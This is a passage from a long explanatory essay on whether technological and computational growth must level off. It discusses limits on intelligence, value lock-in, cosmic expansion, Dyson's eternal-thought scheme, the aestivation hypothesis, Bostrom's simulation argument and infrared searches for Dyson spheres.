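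If new explanations kept revealing new physics that allowed new basic capabilities, Bostrom and Deutsch would disagree about capability too. The box in Bostrom's analogy would then grow as people filled it with sand. Nobody knows whether physics has infinitely many such layers, and no theorem settles the question the way Gödel's does for arithmetic.

### Does intelligence have a maximum?

Hutter's argument for a maximum relies on a formal score between zero and one, with the theoretical agent AIXI scoring highest. The score gives simple environments more weight, which Hutter and Shane Legg justify by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that AIXI may never come to act optimally in its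 actual environment if its prior probabilities are badly chosen.

These criticisms affect which agent ranks highest more than whether there is an upper limit. Any average of scores between zero and one has an upper bound, whatever the weights. But that bound comes from averaging and doesn't show how much room there is above the human level. Ord points out that even the best possible reasoner wouldn't know everything or be able to do everything.

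A theoretical maximum may never stop improvement in practice. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to design a game that even a computer made from all the matter within reach could not play perfectly. Players of such a game could keep getting better as long as they could add computing power.

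If minds did reach maximum intelligence, Hutter says, they could differ only in their speed and the information available to them. Deutsch argues that humans are already at a limit of this kind, because they can understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and memory. Later minds would only have more of both. Hutter disagrees because humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and he sees no good reason to think that people are near the top of the scale. Even if Deutsch is right, a mind with vastly more speed and memory could make discoveries that no human would live to make.

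### Would anyone notice an explosion?

Hutter also asks who would experience an intelligence explosion as an explosion. At first, people outside it could record the fast software minds and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only crude properties, such as heat. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so a very advanced software society might look like noise from the outside.

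The minds inside might not notice an explosion either. If their thoughts and virtual surroundings sped up equally, they would notice only that the outside world, if they could see it, seemed to slow down. If the extra computing power went into more minds instead of faster ones, each mind would be no more intelligent than before.

Yudkowsky's example of ever shorter doublings shows how much the two views can differ. In it, researchers always need two years of their own thinking time to double their speed. The table compares that case with one in which each doubling takes at least one calendar month, perhaps because factories can't work any faster.

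| Doublings of thinking speed | Calendar time, no minimum | Researchers' own time, no minimum | Calendar time, one-month minimum | Researchers' own time, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 years | 10 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 10 | just under 4 years | 20 years | 4.3 years | 93 years |
| 20 | just under 4 years | 40 years | 5.1 years | about 87,000 years |

Without a minimum, outsiders see growth that would become infinite after four years, while the researchers see one doubling every two years, much like the progress of computer chips. Growth still looks very fast to outsiders with the minimum, but the researchers see progress slow almost to a halt. Their twentieth doubling takes one calendar month, which is nearly 44,000 years of thought for them.

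A plateau that seems sudden from the outside could therefore follow a history longer than humanity's. Bostrom considers software minds that run thousands or millions of times as fast as a human brain. If the researchers in the table levelled off after their twentieth doubling, they would already have lived through more than eight times as many years as have passed since farming began, and they would live through about a million more in each further calendar year.

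Most of that time would be useful only for thinking. To a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, a day-long experiment would seem to take over 2,700 years. Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, could advance very far before the next experimental result in physics arrived. Hutter makes a similar point about an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from limited information.

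### What could still change

Vinding lists four things that could keep changing after technology stops improving. A civilisation could acquire more territory. It could gather information, for example about how other civilisations tend to develop, but it would have to choose carefully what to store, because even a perfect space probe has limited memory. It could change its algorithms, although these might also converge on a few best designs. Its goals and values could also change, most likely through competition within the civilisation or with others, but perhaps also through reflection.

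Vinding suggests that very aggressive expansion might weaken a civilisation's internal coordination and cause its values to drift. A civilisation that wanted to keep its values might therefore expand more slowly than its technology allowed.

Values might also become fixed for good. Vinding mentions "lock-in scenarios", in which civilisations differ greatly from one another but hardly change internally. Software minds would make this easier than it has ever been for human societies. Bostrom notes that such minds could be copied exactly and backed up against loss, so a government of them would never have to die or forget its original aims. If minds could also edit themselves, as he expects at technological maturity, they could remove any wish to change.

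Competition works against such stability. Hutter expects that in a society of competing software minds, those that want more computing resources will acquire more and spread, until most of the population shares that aim. Selection would then make values converge, whatever the founders wanted. He also considers a single world government that severely limits individual freedom, which might prevent this competition.

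Even a strong regime would have to survive for a very long time to keep values fixed. Bostrom argues that a pattern with some chance of breaking in each period will almost certainly break eventually, unless that chance falls towards zero fast enough. He applies this to cycles of collapse and recovery, but it applies equally to fixed values. If the chance of a lasting change is one in a thousand per century, the values have an even chance of surviving about 69,000 years and almost no chance of surviving a million. If the chance starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, they have a 99.8% chance of lasting forever.

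Vinding argues that if civilisation is heading for roughly the same technology anyway, pushing technology forward has limited long-term benefits, and improving values and institutions may achieve more. People with many different values have reason to want the best technology, and a civilisation that has it could still hold any of a wide range of values. He adds that computing power has clearly risen over recent decades, while values and institutions have not moved in such a clear direction.

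His inference is strongest if values become fixed at some point and people can influence them beforehand. If values keep drifting, or if competition eventually selects the same ones everywhere, the effects of early efforts to improve them will fade, as an early lead in technology does. Bostrom says the results of completing technology may also depend on which technologies come first and on the laws and institutions in place when they arrive. Speeding up or delaying an invention, such as the means to copy minds or to monitor a whole population, could therefore affect which values last, even if every civilisation ends up with the same technology.

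## Predictions that rest on computing resources: expanding, waiting and running simulations

A civilisation that can no longer get more computing out of each kilogram of matter or joule of energy can still acquire more of both. Writers on the far future have predicted that advanced civilisations will spread through space, save their resources until the universe is colder, and simulate their own past. All three predictions assume that a civilisation wants a great deal of computing, and they depend on how far computing can grow.

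### Expanding into space

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that more resources help with nearly any goal. With more resources, a civilisation that values happiness can run more happy minds, and one that values knowledge can store and process more of it.

The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can acquire these resources. Suppose craft spread out in all directions at a constant speed *v*. After time *t* they have reached a sphere of radius *vt*, with a volume of

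*V* = (4/3)π*v*³*t*³

New territory comes only from the surface of the sphere, while the total includes everything inside it. The growth rate is therefore 3/*t*, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Faster craft make the sphere larger at every date but don't change these percentages.

Exponential growth at any positive rate eventually overtakes cubic growth. If both quantities start at 1 in the first year, an exponential that grows by 0.1% a year overtakes the cubic after about 31,000 years, and one that grows by 0.0001% a year does so after about 53 million years.

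Even cubic growth is optimistic, because matter is spread unevenly. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across but only about 1,000 thick. Once a civilisation spans the disc's thickness, the number of stars it holds grows roughly with the square of time. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* applies the cubic limit to information too, since a signal can't spread through more than about (*ct*)³ of space in time *t*.

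If efficiency were still doubling every year, a thousand-year-old civilisation would gain almost nothing by adding 0.3% to its territory. Expansion becomes the main source of growth only after the other sources have nearly run out. The prediction therefore depends on technology levelling off first.

### What it would cost to settle other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that travel between galaxies would be relatively simple for a civilisation that had already spread among the stars. They propose launching craft from a single solar system directly to every galaxy within reach. Each craft would copy itself using local material, and the copies would settle the rest of that galaxy. The title refers to their estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output could power the launches.

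A rough calculation shows why launching the craft takes so little of the Sun's energy. A one-tonne craft moving at half the speed of light carries 1.4 × 10^19 joules of kinetic energy, or about eight days of humanity's present energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 116 million galaxies within reach at that speed. Sending one craft to each would take 2.5 million years of humanity's present energy use but only about four seconds of the Sun's output. Six hours of that output leaves plenty of energy for losses, spare craft and the fuel to slow down.

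The difficult part is building a self-copying machine that can travel for up to billions of years, land and then build an industry from raw rock. Nobody has built anything close to it. If such machines are impossible, expansion would take far more resources, because each new settlement would need supplies from the old ones. Sandberg and colleagues think that self-copying machines would remove almost any limit on how much solid matter a civilisation could use, and they rely on spare copies to deal with accidents on the way.

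### The reachable universe

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so craft can never catch up with galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord calls the region we could still influence the "affectable universe" and gives its radius as about 16.5 billion light years. The slower the craft, the less of this region they could reach. The table shows Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of how much mass a civilisation could reach.

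| Speed of the craft | Distance in billions of light years | Total mass in kg | Mass in stars in kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No travel beyond the home supercluster | 0.3 | 3.3 × 10^47 | 2.7 × 10^45 |
| 50% of the speed of light | 4.0 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 5.2 × 10^48 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 3.5 × 10^49 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 2.3 × 10^52 | 1.9 × 10^50 |

A supercluster is a group of galaxy clusters. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the total mass in each row, thin gas makes up most of the rest, and stars account for less than 1%. A civilisation that could use only planets and asteroids would have about a thousandth of a percent of the total mass.

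The stars within reach at 99% of the speed of light together have about 10^20 times the mass of the Sun, so expansion could add about 20 orders of magnitude to what a civilisation can do in one solar system. Forethought estimates 32 orders of magnitude for growth inside the solar system. That growth might be over within decades, while growth from expansion would take billions of years.

Territory would level off as well. If the expansion of space were purely exponential from today and craft travelled at almost the speed of light, the share of all reachable matter that they had reached after time *t* would be

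(1 − e^(−*Ht*))³

where 1/*H* is about 14 billion years. The share is 0.03% after one billion years, 13% after 10 billion and 92% after 50 billion. Growth is almost exactly cubic at first and then flattens towards a ceiling that no engineering could raise, unless physicists are wrong about the expansion.

Waiting to set out lowers this ceiling. On the same simplified assumption, the reachable volume shrinks by one part in 4.7 billion a year, close to Ord's figure of about one in five billion. A million-year delay loses about 0.02% of the reachable matter, and a billion-year delay loses 19%. A civilisation therefore has little need to hurry unless a rival might arrive first. One reason to delay, Vinding suggests, is that aggressive expansion might destroy valuable information about how other civilisations develop.

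The value of distant territory depends on whether its owners need to stay in touch. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, calculate that in about 150 billion years the expansion will have stretched light from outside our supercluster by a factor of 5,000, and that after a little more than two trillion years nobody inside will be able to detect it. A civilisation that values shared knowledge gains little from settlements it will lose contact with, but one that values happiness wherever it occurs still gains from all of them.

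A civilisation could also try to bring matter home before contact ends. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could gather at most about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. Moving the matter would use up most of it as fuel, leaving about 8% of the reachable total. If dark matter and thin gas couldn't serve as fuel, the amount gathered would be about a hundred times smaller.

### Can finite resources support endless thought?

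In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a civilisation could think forever on a fixed stock of matter and energy. If so, the limit on those resources would not matter much. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain rather than its material, so minds could move to hardware suited to the cold. He also assumed that a mind at half the temperature would run at half the speed but otherwise feel the same.

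Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, so a mind at half the temperature releases half as much heat per thought and gets twice as many thoughts from each joule. It also thinks half as often, which cuts its power to a quarter. But the greatest power that matter can radiate falls with the cube of temperature, while the mind's heat output falls only with the square, so below some temperature the mind can't get rid of its own heat.

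Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind sleeps for a growing share of the time, and its radiators keep working while it sleeps. Suppose temperature falls as *t*^(−*p*) and the share of time spent awake falls in proportion to temperature. Two totals then matter:

- Experienced time adds up at a rate proportional to *t*^(−2*p*), and its total is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2.
- Energy use is proportional to *t*^(−3*p*), and its total is finite if *p* is above 1/3.

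Any *p* above 1/3 and up to 1/2 gives endless experience on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8, which makes experienced time grow with the fourth root of calendar time, so calendar time must grow 16-fold for experienced time to double. He estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on less energy than the Sun radiates in a day.

Dyson also wanted memory to grow without limit, since immortals with a finite memory would eventually have to erase the memory of their own origins. Digital memory needs more atoms to store more bits. He proposed analog memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which an observer can measure to more digits as the universe expands. Its capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time, but without limit. If it worked, it would remove the main obstacle to Deutsch's endless growth of knowledge with a finite amount of matter.

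Dyson published this almost twenty years before astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman show why hibernation would not allow endless thought if the dark energy driving the acceleration has a constant density. In that case, a horizon surrounds every observer and emits radiation at about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. No mind can stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

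They also give objections that don't depend on acceleration. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will one day fail, with nobody awake to repair it. A finite system also has a finite number of states, so it can't perform infinitely many calculations if each one leaves it in a state of lower energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts that Dyson's scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but reports that Dyson later defended its central idea by replacing digital computers with analog ones. It treats the exchange as a real debate, and the argument about states is less secure than the one about temperature because it relies on assumptions about how any mind must work.

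### A finite total

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman put a number on the total. They imagine machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Their calculation has three steps:

- A beam can get home only if it starts within half the distance to the horizon, which encloses an eighth of the volume.
- The expansion stretches the light on its way and dilutes the matter before the machines reach it, which leaves on average an eighth of the energy. The collectable total is therefore 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.
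- Dividing this by Landauer's limit at the temperature of the horizon gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Leaving the computers where the matter is and sending only the results home would not help. Each outpost would have a limited time before it lost contact, and the total amount of computation would be several times smaller.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, which is how long 399 doublings from a single bit would take at 18 months each. At one doubling a month, the same 399 doublings would take 33 years. In practice, exponential growth would have to stop much sooner than 600 years, since nobody can collect the energy of distant galaxies in that time.

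The limit applies to computing that erases information. Reversible computing could do more with the same energy, but not an unlimited amount. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the limit would be much lower. If it faded away, there would be no minimum temperature, and Dyson's scheme would have to overcome only the other objections. If dark energy is constant, Krauss and Starkman put the limit on how long a civilisation could last at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years.

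### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule saved for a colder era can erase more bits. Sandberg and colleagues base their *aestivation hypothesis* on this. Aestivation means sleeping through a hot season. They suggest that a mature civilisation would quickly gather resources, then shut down almost everything until the universe had cooled.

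Radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps space at 2.7 kelvin. The expansion of the universe cools this radiation exponentially, and Sandberg and colleagues expect the temperature to reach its minimum, set by faint radiation from the cosmic horizon, in about 1.4 trillion years. They claim that a given amount of energy could then power 10^30 times as much computing as it can today, because the temperature would be lower by that factor. With that gain, the Earth's mass could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

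The minimum temperature also gives the civilisation a reason to wake up. If the universe kept cooling forever, the civilisation would always gain by waiting a little longer, so it would never use the resources it had saved.

No plausible machine could achieve the full gain. A computer heats itself when it runs, so it stays close to the background temperature only if it runs extremely slowly. At the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10^−8 kelvin, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors, so further cooling no longer makes storage more reliable. The table shows how many bits could be erased at different temperatures with 1.8 × 10^62 joules, the energy in the ordinary matter of a supercluster.

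| Case | Temperature in kelvin | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything today | 2.7 | 7 × 10^84 | – |
| Finish within 10^33 years, before protons might decay | 7.6 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^90 | 360,000 times |
| Stop cooling where tunnelling takes over | 10^−8 | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million times |
| Reach the minimum temperature | 2.7 × 10^−30 | 7 × 10^114 | 10^30 times |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 bits for the case with a 10^33-year deadline, but their figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90. They describe the tunnelling case as more realistic. A 270-million-fold gain is still very large, but 22 orders of magnitude below the headline figure. The wait would also be shorter, at about 270 billion years.

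To wait, a civilisation must also care about the distant future, stop its members from starting early and guard its stores against newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues think patience would be the easiest of these, because minds that can switch themselves off would not experience the wait.

### Why a civilisation need not sleep

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that today's universe is full of things that can absorb the entropy of erased bits because they are far from equilibrium. Sandberg and colleagues assume instead that all this entropy goes into the background radiation of space, and the energy this takes does depend on how warm that radiation is.

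For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold object can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the cold object until both have the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start, so it is the same today as in a trillion years. The objection uses the same idea as Bennett's earlier work on reversible computing. If a civilisation wastes nothing and keeps its heat in containers, it can compute now and still have the same energy to use against a colder sky later.

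Waiting becomes worthwhile only after everything within reach has come to a single temperature. Suppose a civilisation then has a store of warm matter at 300 kelvin. The number of bits it can erase by letting heat flow into space is proportional to

*x* − 1 − ln *x*

where *x* is the temperature of the store divided by that of space. If space is at 3 kelvin, *x* is 100 and the result is 94. If the civilisation waits until space is at 0.03 kelvin, *x* is 10,000 and the result is 9,990, or 106 times as much. An impatient civilisation that cools its store to 3 kelvin at once, then follows the background down in tiny steps, gets almost nothing beyond the first 94. At this stage Sandberg and colleagues are right, and patience pays.

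Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the civilisation could avoid waiting by building large insulated boxes that trap some of the background radiation, then putting its entropy into the boxes instead of open space. It could continue until it ran out of matter for boxes. A cooling universe is therefore another reason to take control of matter early, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

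The objection refutes the claim that using resources now wastes most of their value, but not the more limited claim that a colder universe makes a large amount of extra computing possible at the very end. A mature civilisation would have work to do in both eras. But its advantage in the early era depends on nearly perfect insulation, and a civilisation that let its waste heat escape into space would lose some of what it could have gained by waiting. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model treats the background as an unlimited store of heat, and that a more realistic model might undermine both arguments.

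### Simulating the past

Bostrom's 2003 article *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* considers what a civilisation might do with so much computing. He defines an *ancestor-simulation* as a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. He assumes, as Dyson did, that minds can run on material other than brain tissue. He also assumes that the simulators can leave out any detail of the surroundings that nobody in the simulation would notice.

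He estimates the number of operations needed to simulate all of human history by multiplying 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the product is about 10^34 to 10^37. The difference hardly affects his argument, because he takes 10^42 operations a second as a rough figure for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a machine could run the simulation in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, even at the higher figure of 10^37 operations.

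Such a computer would also need a star to power it. Even at Landauer's limit, with 10 bits erased per operation, 10^42 operations a second would take about 160,000 times as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth. With the best possible chips of the present type, it would take about twice the Sun's output.

From these estimates Bostrom concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

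- Almost no civilisations at our level go on to acquire this much computing.
- Almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that eventually run ancestor-simulations, and let *N* be the average number each of them runs. If simulated and original histories contain about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is

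*fN*/(*fN* + 1)

If *N* is a trillion, this share is close to 1 unless *f* is close to zero. The first two statements describe the two ways *f* could be that low.

### If computing levels off much lower

A lower ceiling on computing reduces *N*. Suppose a civilisation uses a thousandth of its computing for ancestor-simulations for a thousand years, the same as using all of it for one year. The table shows how many simulations it could run with different energy supplies and chips, assuming that one operation on 8-bit numbers equals one of Bostrom's brain operations.

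| Energy supply | Chips | Histories at 10^37 operations each | Histories at 10^34 operations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | Best of late 2026 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Humanity's present use | Best possible of the present type | 0.08 | 80 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | Best possible of the present type | 660 | 660,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | Best possible of the present type | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
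| Bostrom's planet-sized computer | Not specified | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^15 |

If energy and chips both stayed at today's level, even a determined civilisation could barely run one simulated history. Most people would then live in original histories, and Bostrom's third statement would be false. But the argument can work without much better chips, because the energy supply matters more than chip efficiency. Present transistor technology, developed to its limit and powered by the Sun's entire output, could run over a trillion histories.

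The argument loses its force when *N* is not much larger than 1/*f*. If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, *N* has to be well above a thousand. At 660 histories, only about 40% of people are simulated. Reaching a thousand histories takes around 3 × 10^32 operations a second, using the higher estimate of the computing each history needs. Simulated people would therefore still be the majority if computing levelled off nine orders of magnitude below Bostrom's planetary computer.

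If simulating convincing surroundings took a million times as much computing as simulating the minds in them, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of a million. At the higher estimate of the computing needed per history, the Sun's whole output would still be enough for about 1.4 million histories, but the sunlight reaching the Earth would not be enough for one.

At the extreme, the simulators might have to reproduce every physical event. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits so far. That number of operations is about as large as Krauss and Starkman's limit on all the information a civilisation can ever process. An exact simulation of the universe's past would therefore use up roughly all the computation available to a civilisation in the future, so the simulation argument works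 only if shortcuts are possible.

These limits come from the physics of our universe. *Universe creation on a computer* points out that our universe could be a simulation running on a computer in another universe, even if nobody here can process an infinite amount of information. Levelling-off here therefore can't prove that we aren't simulated, but it can remove Bostrom's reason for thinking that we are, because he argues from what civilisations like ours could eventually build.

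### Would anyone run them?

Bostrom suggests several reasons why a civilisation able to simulate history might choose not to. It might think recreating so much suffering is wrong and ban the practice. Its scientists might already know everything such a simulation could teach them. Its members might have ways of entertaining themselves that take far fewer resources.

The more computing power civilisations have, the less likely these reasons are to keep simulated people in the minority. If each willing civilisation runs a trillion histories, simulated people are the majority unless fewer than one civilisation in a trillion is willing. If each can run only a hundred, most people live in original histories as long as fewer than 1% of civilisations are willing. Nobody has evidence about the motives of such civilisations, so we can't choose between Bostrom's second and third statements by calculating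 computing power. He thought it reasonable to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among all three.

A late era in which computing takes less energy would add to the number of possible histories. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that, if such an era is possible, we are more likely to be a historical simulation running in it than the original population. Their suggestion depends on how much computing the late era allows, and just as heavily on whether anyone then would still be interested in the 21st century.

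Bostrom's first statement would be true if development levelled off, even without the extinction it can seem to predict. If energy use and computing settled permanently near their present levels in almost every civilisation, almost none could run many ancestor-simulations.

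## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

If development usually continues long after a singularity, the results might be visible from Earth. The disc of the Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, so some civilisations could have had a head start of billions of years. Settling the galaxy would take only 1 to 100 million years, according to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). But astronomers have found no sign of any alien civilisation. They call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?"

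Astronomers can search for alien civilisations by looking for their waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) argues that a civilisation's energy supply could grow exponentially towards physical limits. In the long run, the civilisation has to get rid of energy as fast as it collects it, most naturally as mid-infrared radiation. More efficient computers would do more with each joule, but they would not hide this heat.

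In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale based on energy use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II all the energy of its star, and Type III all the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later set these levels at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts, which puts humanity at about 0.72 on this scale. Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth would take a civilisation roughly to Type I, and its 32 orders of magnitude in the solar system would take it to Type II.

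A Type II civilisation would need a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around a star. The swarm would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. If civilisations are common and usually reach this stage, some stars, and perhaps whole galaxies, should be unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

### Waste heat from galaxies

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) explains why a search should include other galaxies. Humanity would need about 10^17 times its current area of solar panels to surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, but its most distant probes would only have to travel a few thousand times as far as they have to reach the nearest star. A civilisation able to build a Dyson sphere could therefore probably travel between stars too. Since settling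 a galaxy takes much less time than the galaxy's age, most galaxies should be either unsettled or fully settled.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used the infrared space telescope WISE, which was a thousand times as sensitive as its predecessor. The survey covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. The figure could be above 50% in 50 galaxies, but dust heated by newborn stars produces the same kind of glow.

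Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, were able to detect much smaller swarms by modelling each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together. They used measurements in 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. To test the method, they added the effects of simulated swarms to the data for 129 real galaxies and checked whether the model found them. It could detect swarms that used 4 to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little star formation. In spiral galaxies, where dust makes swarms harder to detect, they had to use about 20%.

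None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light, but a sample this small cannot rule out rare swarms. If 2.3% of galaxies contained detectable swarms and the method never missed one, a sample of 129 would still contain none 5% of the time. After allowing for missed detections, Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms using a quarter of the starlight.

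They also review two other searches, by B. C. Lacki in 2016 and by B.-L. Huang and co-authors in 2026. The table compares all four.

| Search | Galaxies | What it tested for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | Swarms using most of the starlight | None above 85%; 50 galaxies possibly above 50% |
| Lacki | about 3 million | Galaxies completely enclosed and barely warmer than empty space | None |
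| Huang and co-authors | about 20,000 | Total mid-infrared light, whatever its source | Swarms use at most 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight in a typical galaxy |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Swarms above about 4% in quiet galaxies and 20% in spirals | None |

Huang's limits look the strictest, but they depend on the assumption that every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way. They also leave out galaxies with active black holes or intense star formation, where a swarm would be hardest to recognise.

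A civilisation could also use most of a galaxy's stars without using most of its light. The brightest stars supply most of the light, but small stars are far more numerous and live much longer, which would make them attractive to a civilisation planning for the distant future. The results are therefore strong evidence against widespread civilisations that use most of their galaxy's starlight, and weaker evidence against those that use less.

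A civilisation on humanity's present scale would be undetectable from another galaxy. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, who points similar instruments at the Sun and the thousand or so stars around it. Even a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The waste heat from humanity's solar panels in space, about 40 megawatts, is 22 orders of magnitude below the light of those stars. A civilisation could therefore grow until it used its own star's entire output, stop growing, and remain invisible to astronomers in other galaxies.

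### Waste heat from nearby stars

Dyson spheres around individual stars are detectable only within the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years for Dyson swarms at temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin that captured at least a tenth of their star's light. About 320,000 of the stars had usable readings at the longest infrared wavelengths, and about 11,000 of those resembled a star with a swarm. Further checks, such as removing stars inside dust clouds and stars with weak signals, left 368. Inspection showed that 328 of these were blended with another source of light. Seven candidates, all small red stars, survived all the checks.

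A red star can also appear to have extra infrared light because a distant galaxy happens to lie behind it. Some galaxies contain black holes wrapped in hot dust, which makes them bright in the mid-infrared and almost invisible at shorter wavelengths. WISE's images are too blurred to separate such a galaxy from a star in front of it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, and *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) identified one of those sources as an active galaxy.

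Astronomers later added three more candidates. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light came from the stars' positions. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates, D and E. A swarm at the estimated temperature would appear within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star. The observations showed that the infrared light came from galaxies about one arcsecond away on the sky and billions of light years behind the stars.

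| Candidates | Evidence for a background source by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Identified as background galaxies |
| B, C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign |

Candidate D had also shown no obvious sign of contamination in the archives, so candidate I's clean record does little to support the idea that it is a Dyson sphere. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven original candidates.

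These searches rule out a Milky Way full of Dyson spheres, but a small fraction of stars could still have them. If 100,000 of the galaxy's 200 billion stars had one, a sample of five million stars would contain 2.5 on average, and would contain none about 8% of the time. The real search would also have missed some, because it rejected blended images and stars whose brightness varied. An earlier *Project Hephaistos* study of more than 100 million stars set firmer limits. It found that at most about one star in 100,000 could have the kind of swarm that is easiest to detect, which would still allow up to about two million in the galaxy.

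### Levelling off not far above the present

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that we see no alien civilisations because every civilisation's technology, and especially its energy use, levels off somewhat above ours and far below Type II. In his account, no civilisation builds Dyson spheres or powerful beacons, either because none can or because none needs that much energy.

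He assumes that the number of civilisations in the galaxy is far above one and far below the number of suitable stars, and takes a value midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 100,000. He suggests that these civilisations get bored before they fill the galaxy with probes. After about a hundred encounters with others at the same level, in his view, the next is no longer worth the risk of releasing machines that copy themselves. Probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would reach that many civilisations in about 1.9 million years, after covering around 1,800 light years.

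Corbet supports his claim of a plateau with signs of slowing on Earth. Scientific papers have become less disruptive, for example, and energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. These trends come from an economy in which people do the research and consume the output, so they are a poor guide to one run by machines. Corbet considers a singularity possible but expects it to change the virtual world far more than the physical one. If so, his plateau would apply to energy but not necessarily to knowledge or machine ability.

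A single confirmed Dyson sphere, beacon or alien artefact in the solar system would refute Corbet's argument. Radio searches could also test his estimate of the number of civilisations. If 100,000 were spread evenly through his model of the galaxy's disc, about ten would lie within 650 light years of us. Corbet cites a calculation that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect Earth's leaked signals from that distance. Finding no such signals would count against his estimate, unless most civilisations leak much less than we do.

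### Collapse or a change of aims

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities, such as the model by Bettencourt and colleagues, in which innovations have to come ever faster to postpone a crisis. Such crises occur only if the exponent that links a city's energy use to its population is above 1. Wong and Bartlett extend this to a planet so well connected that it behaves like one city.

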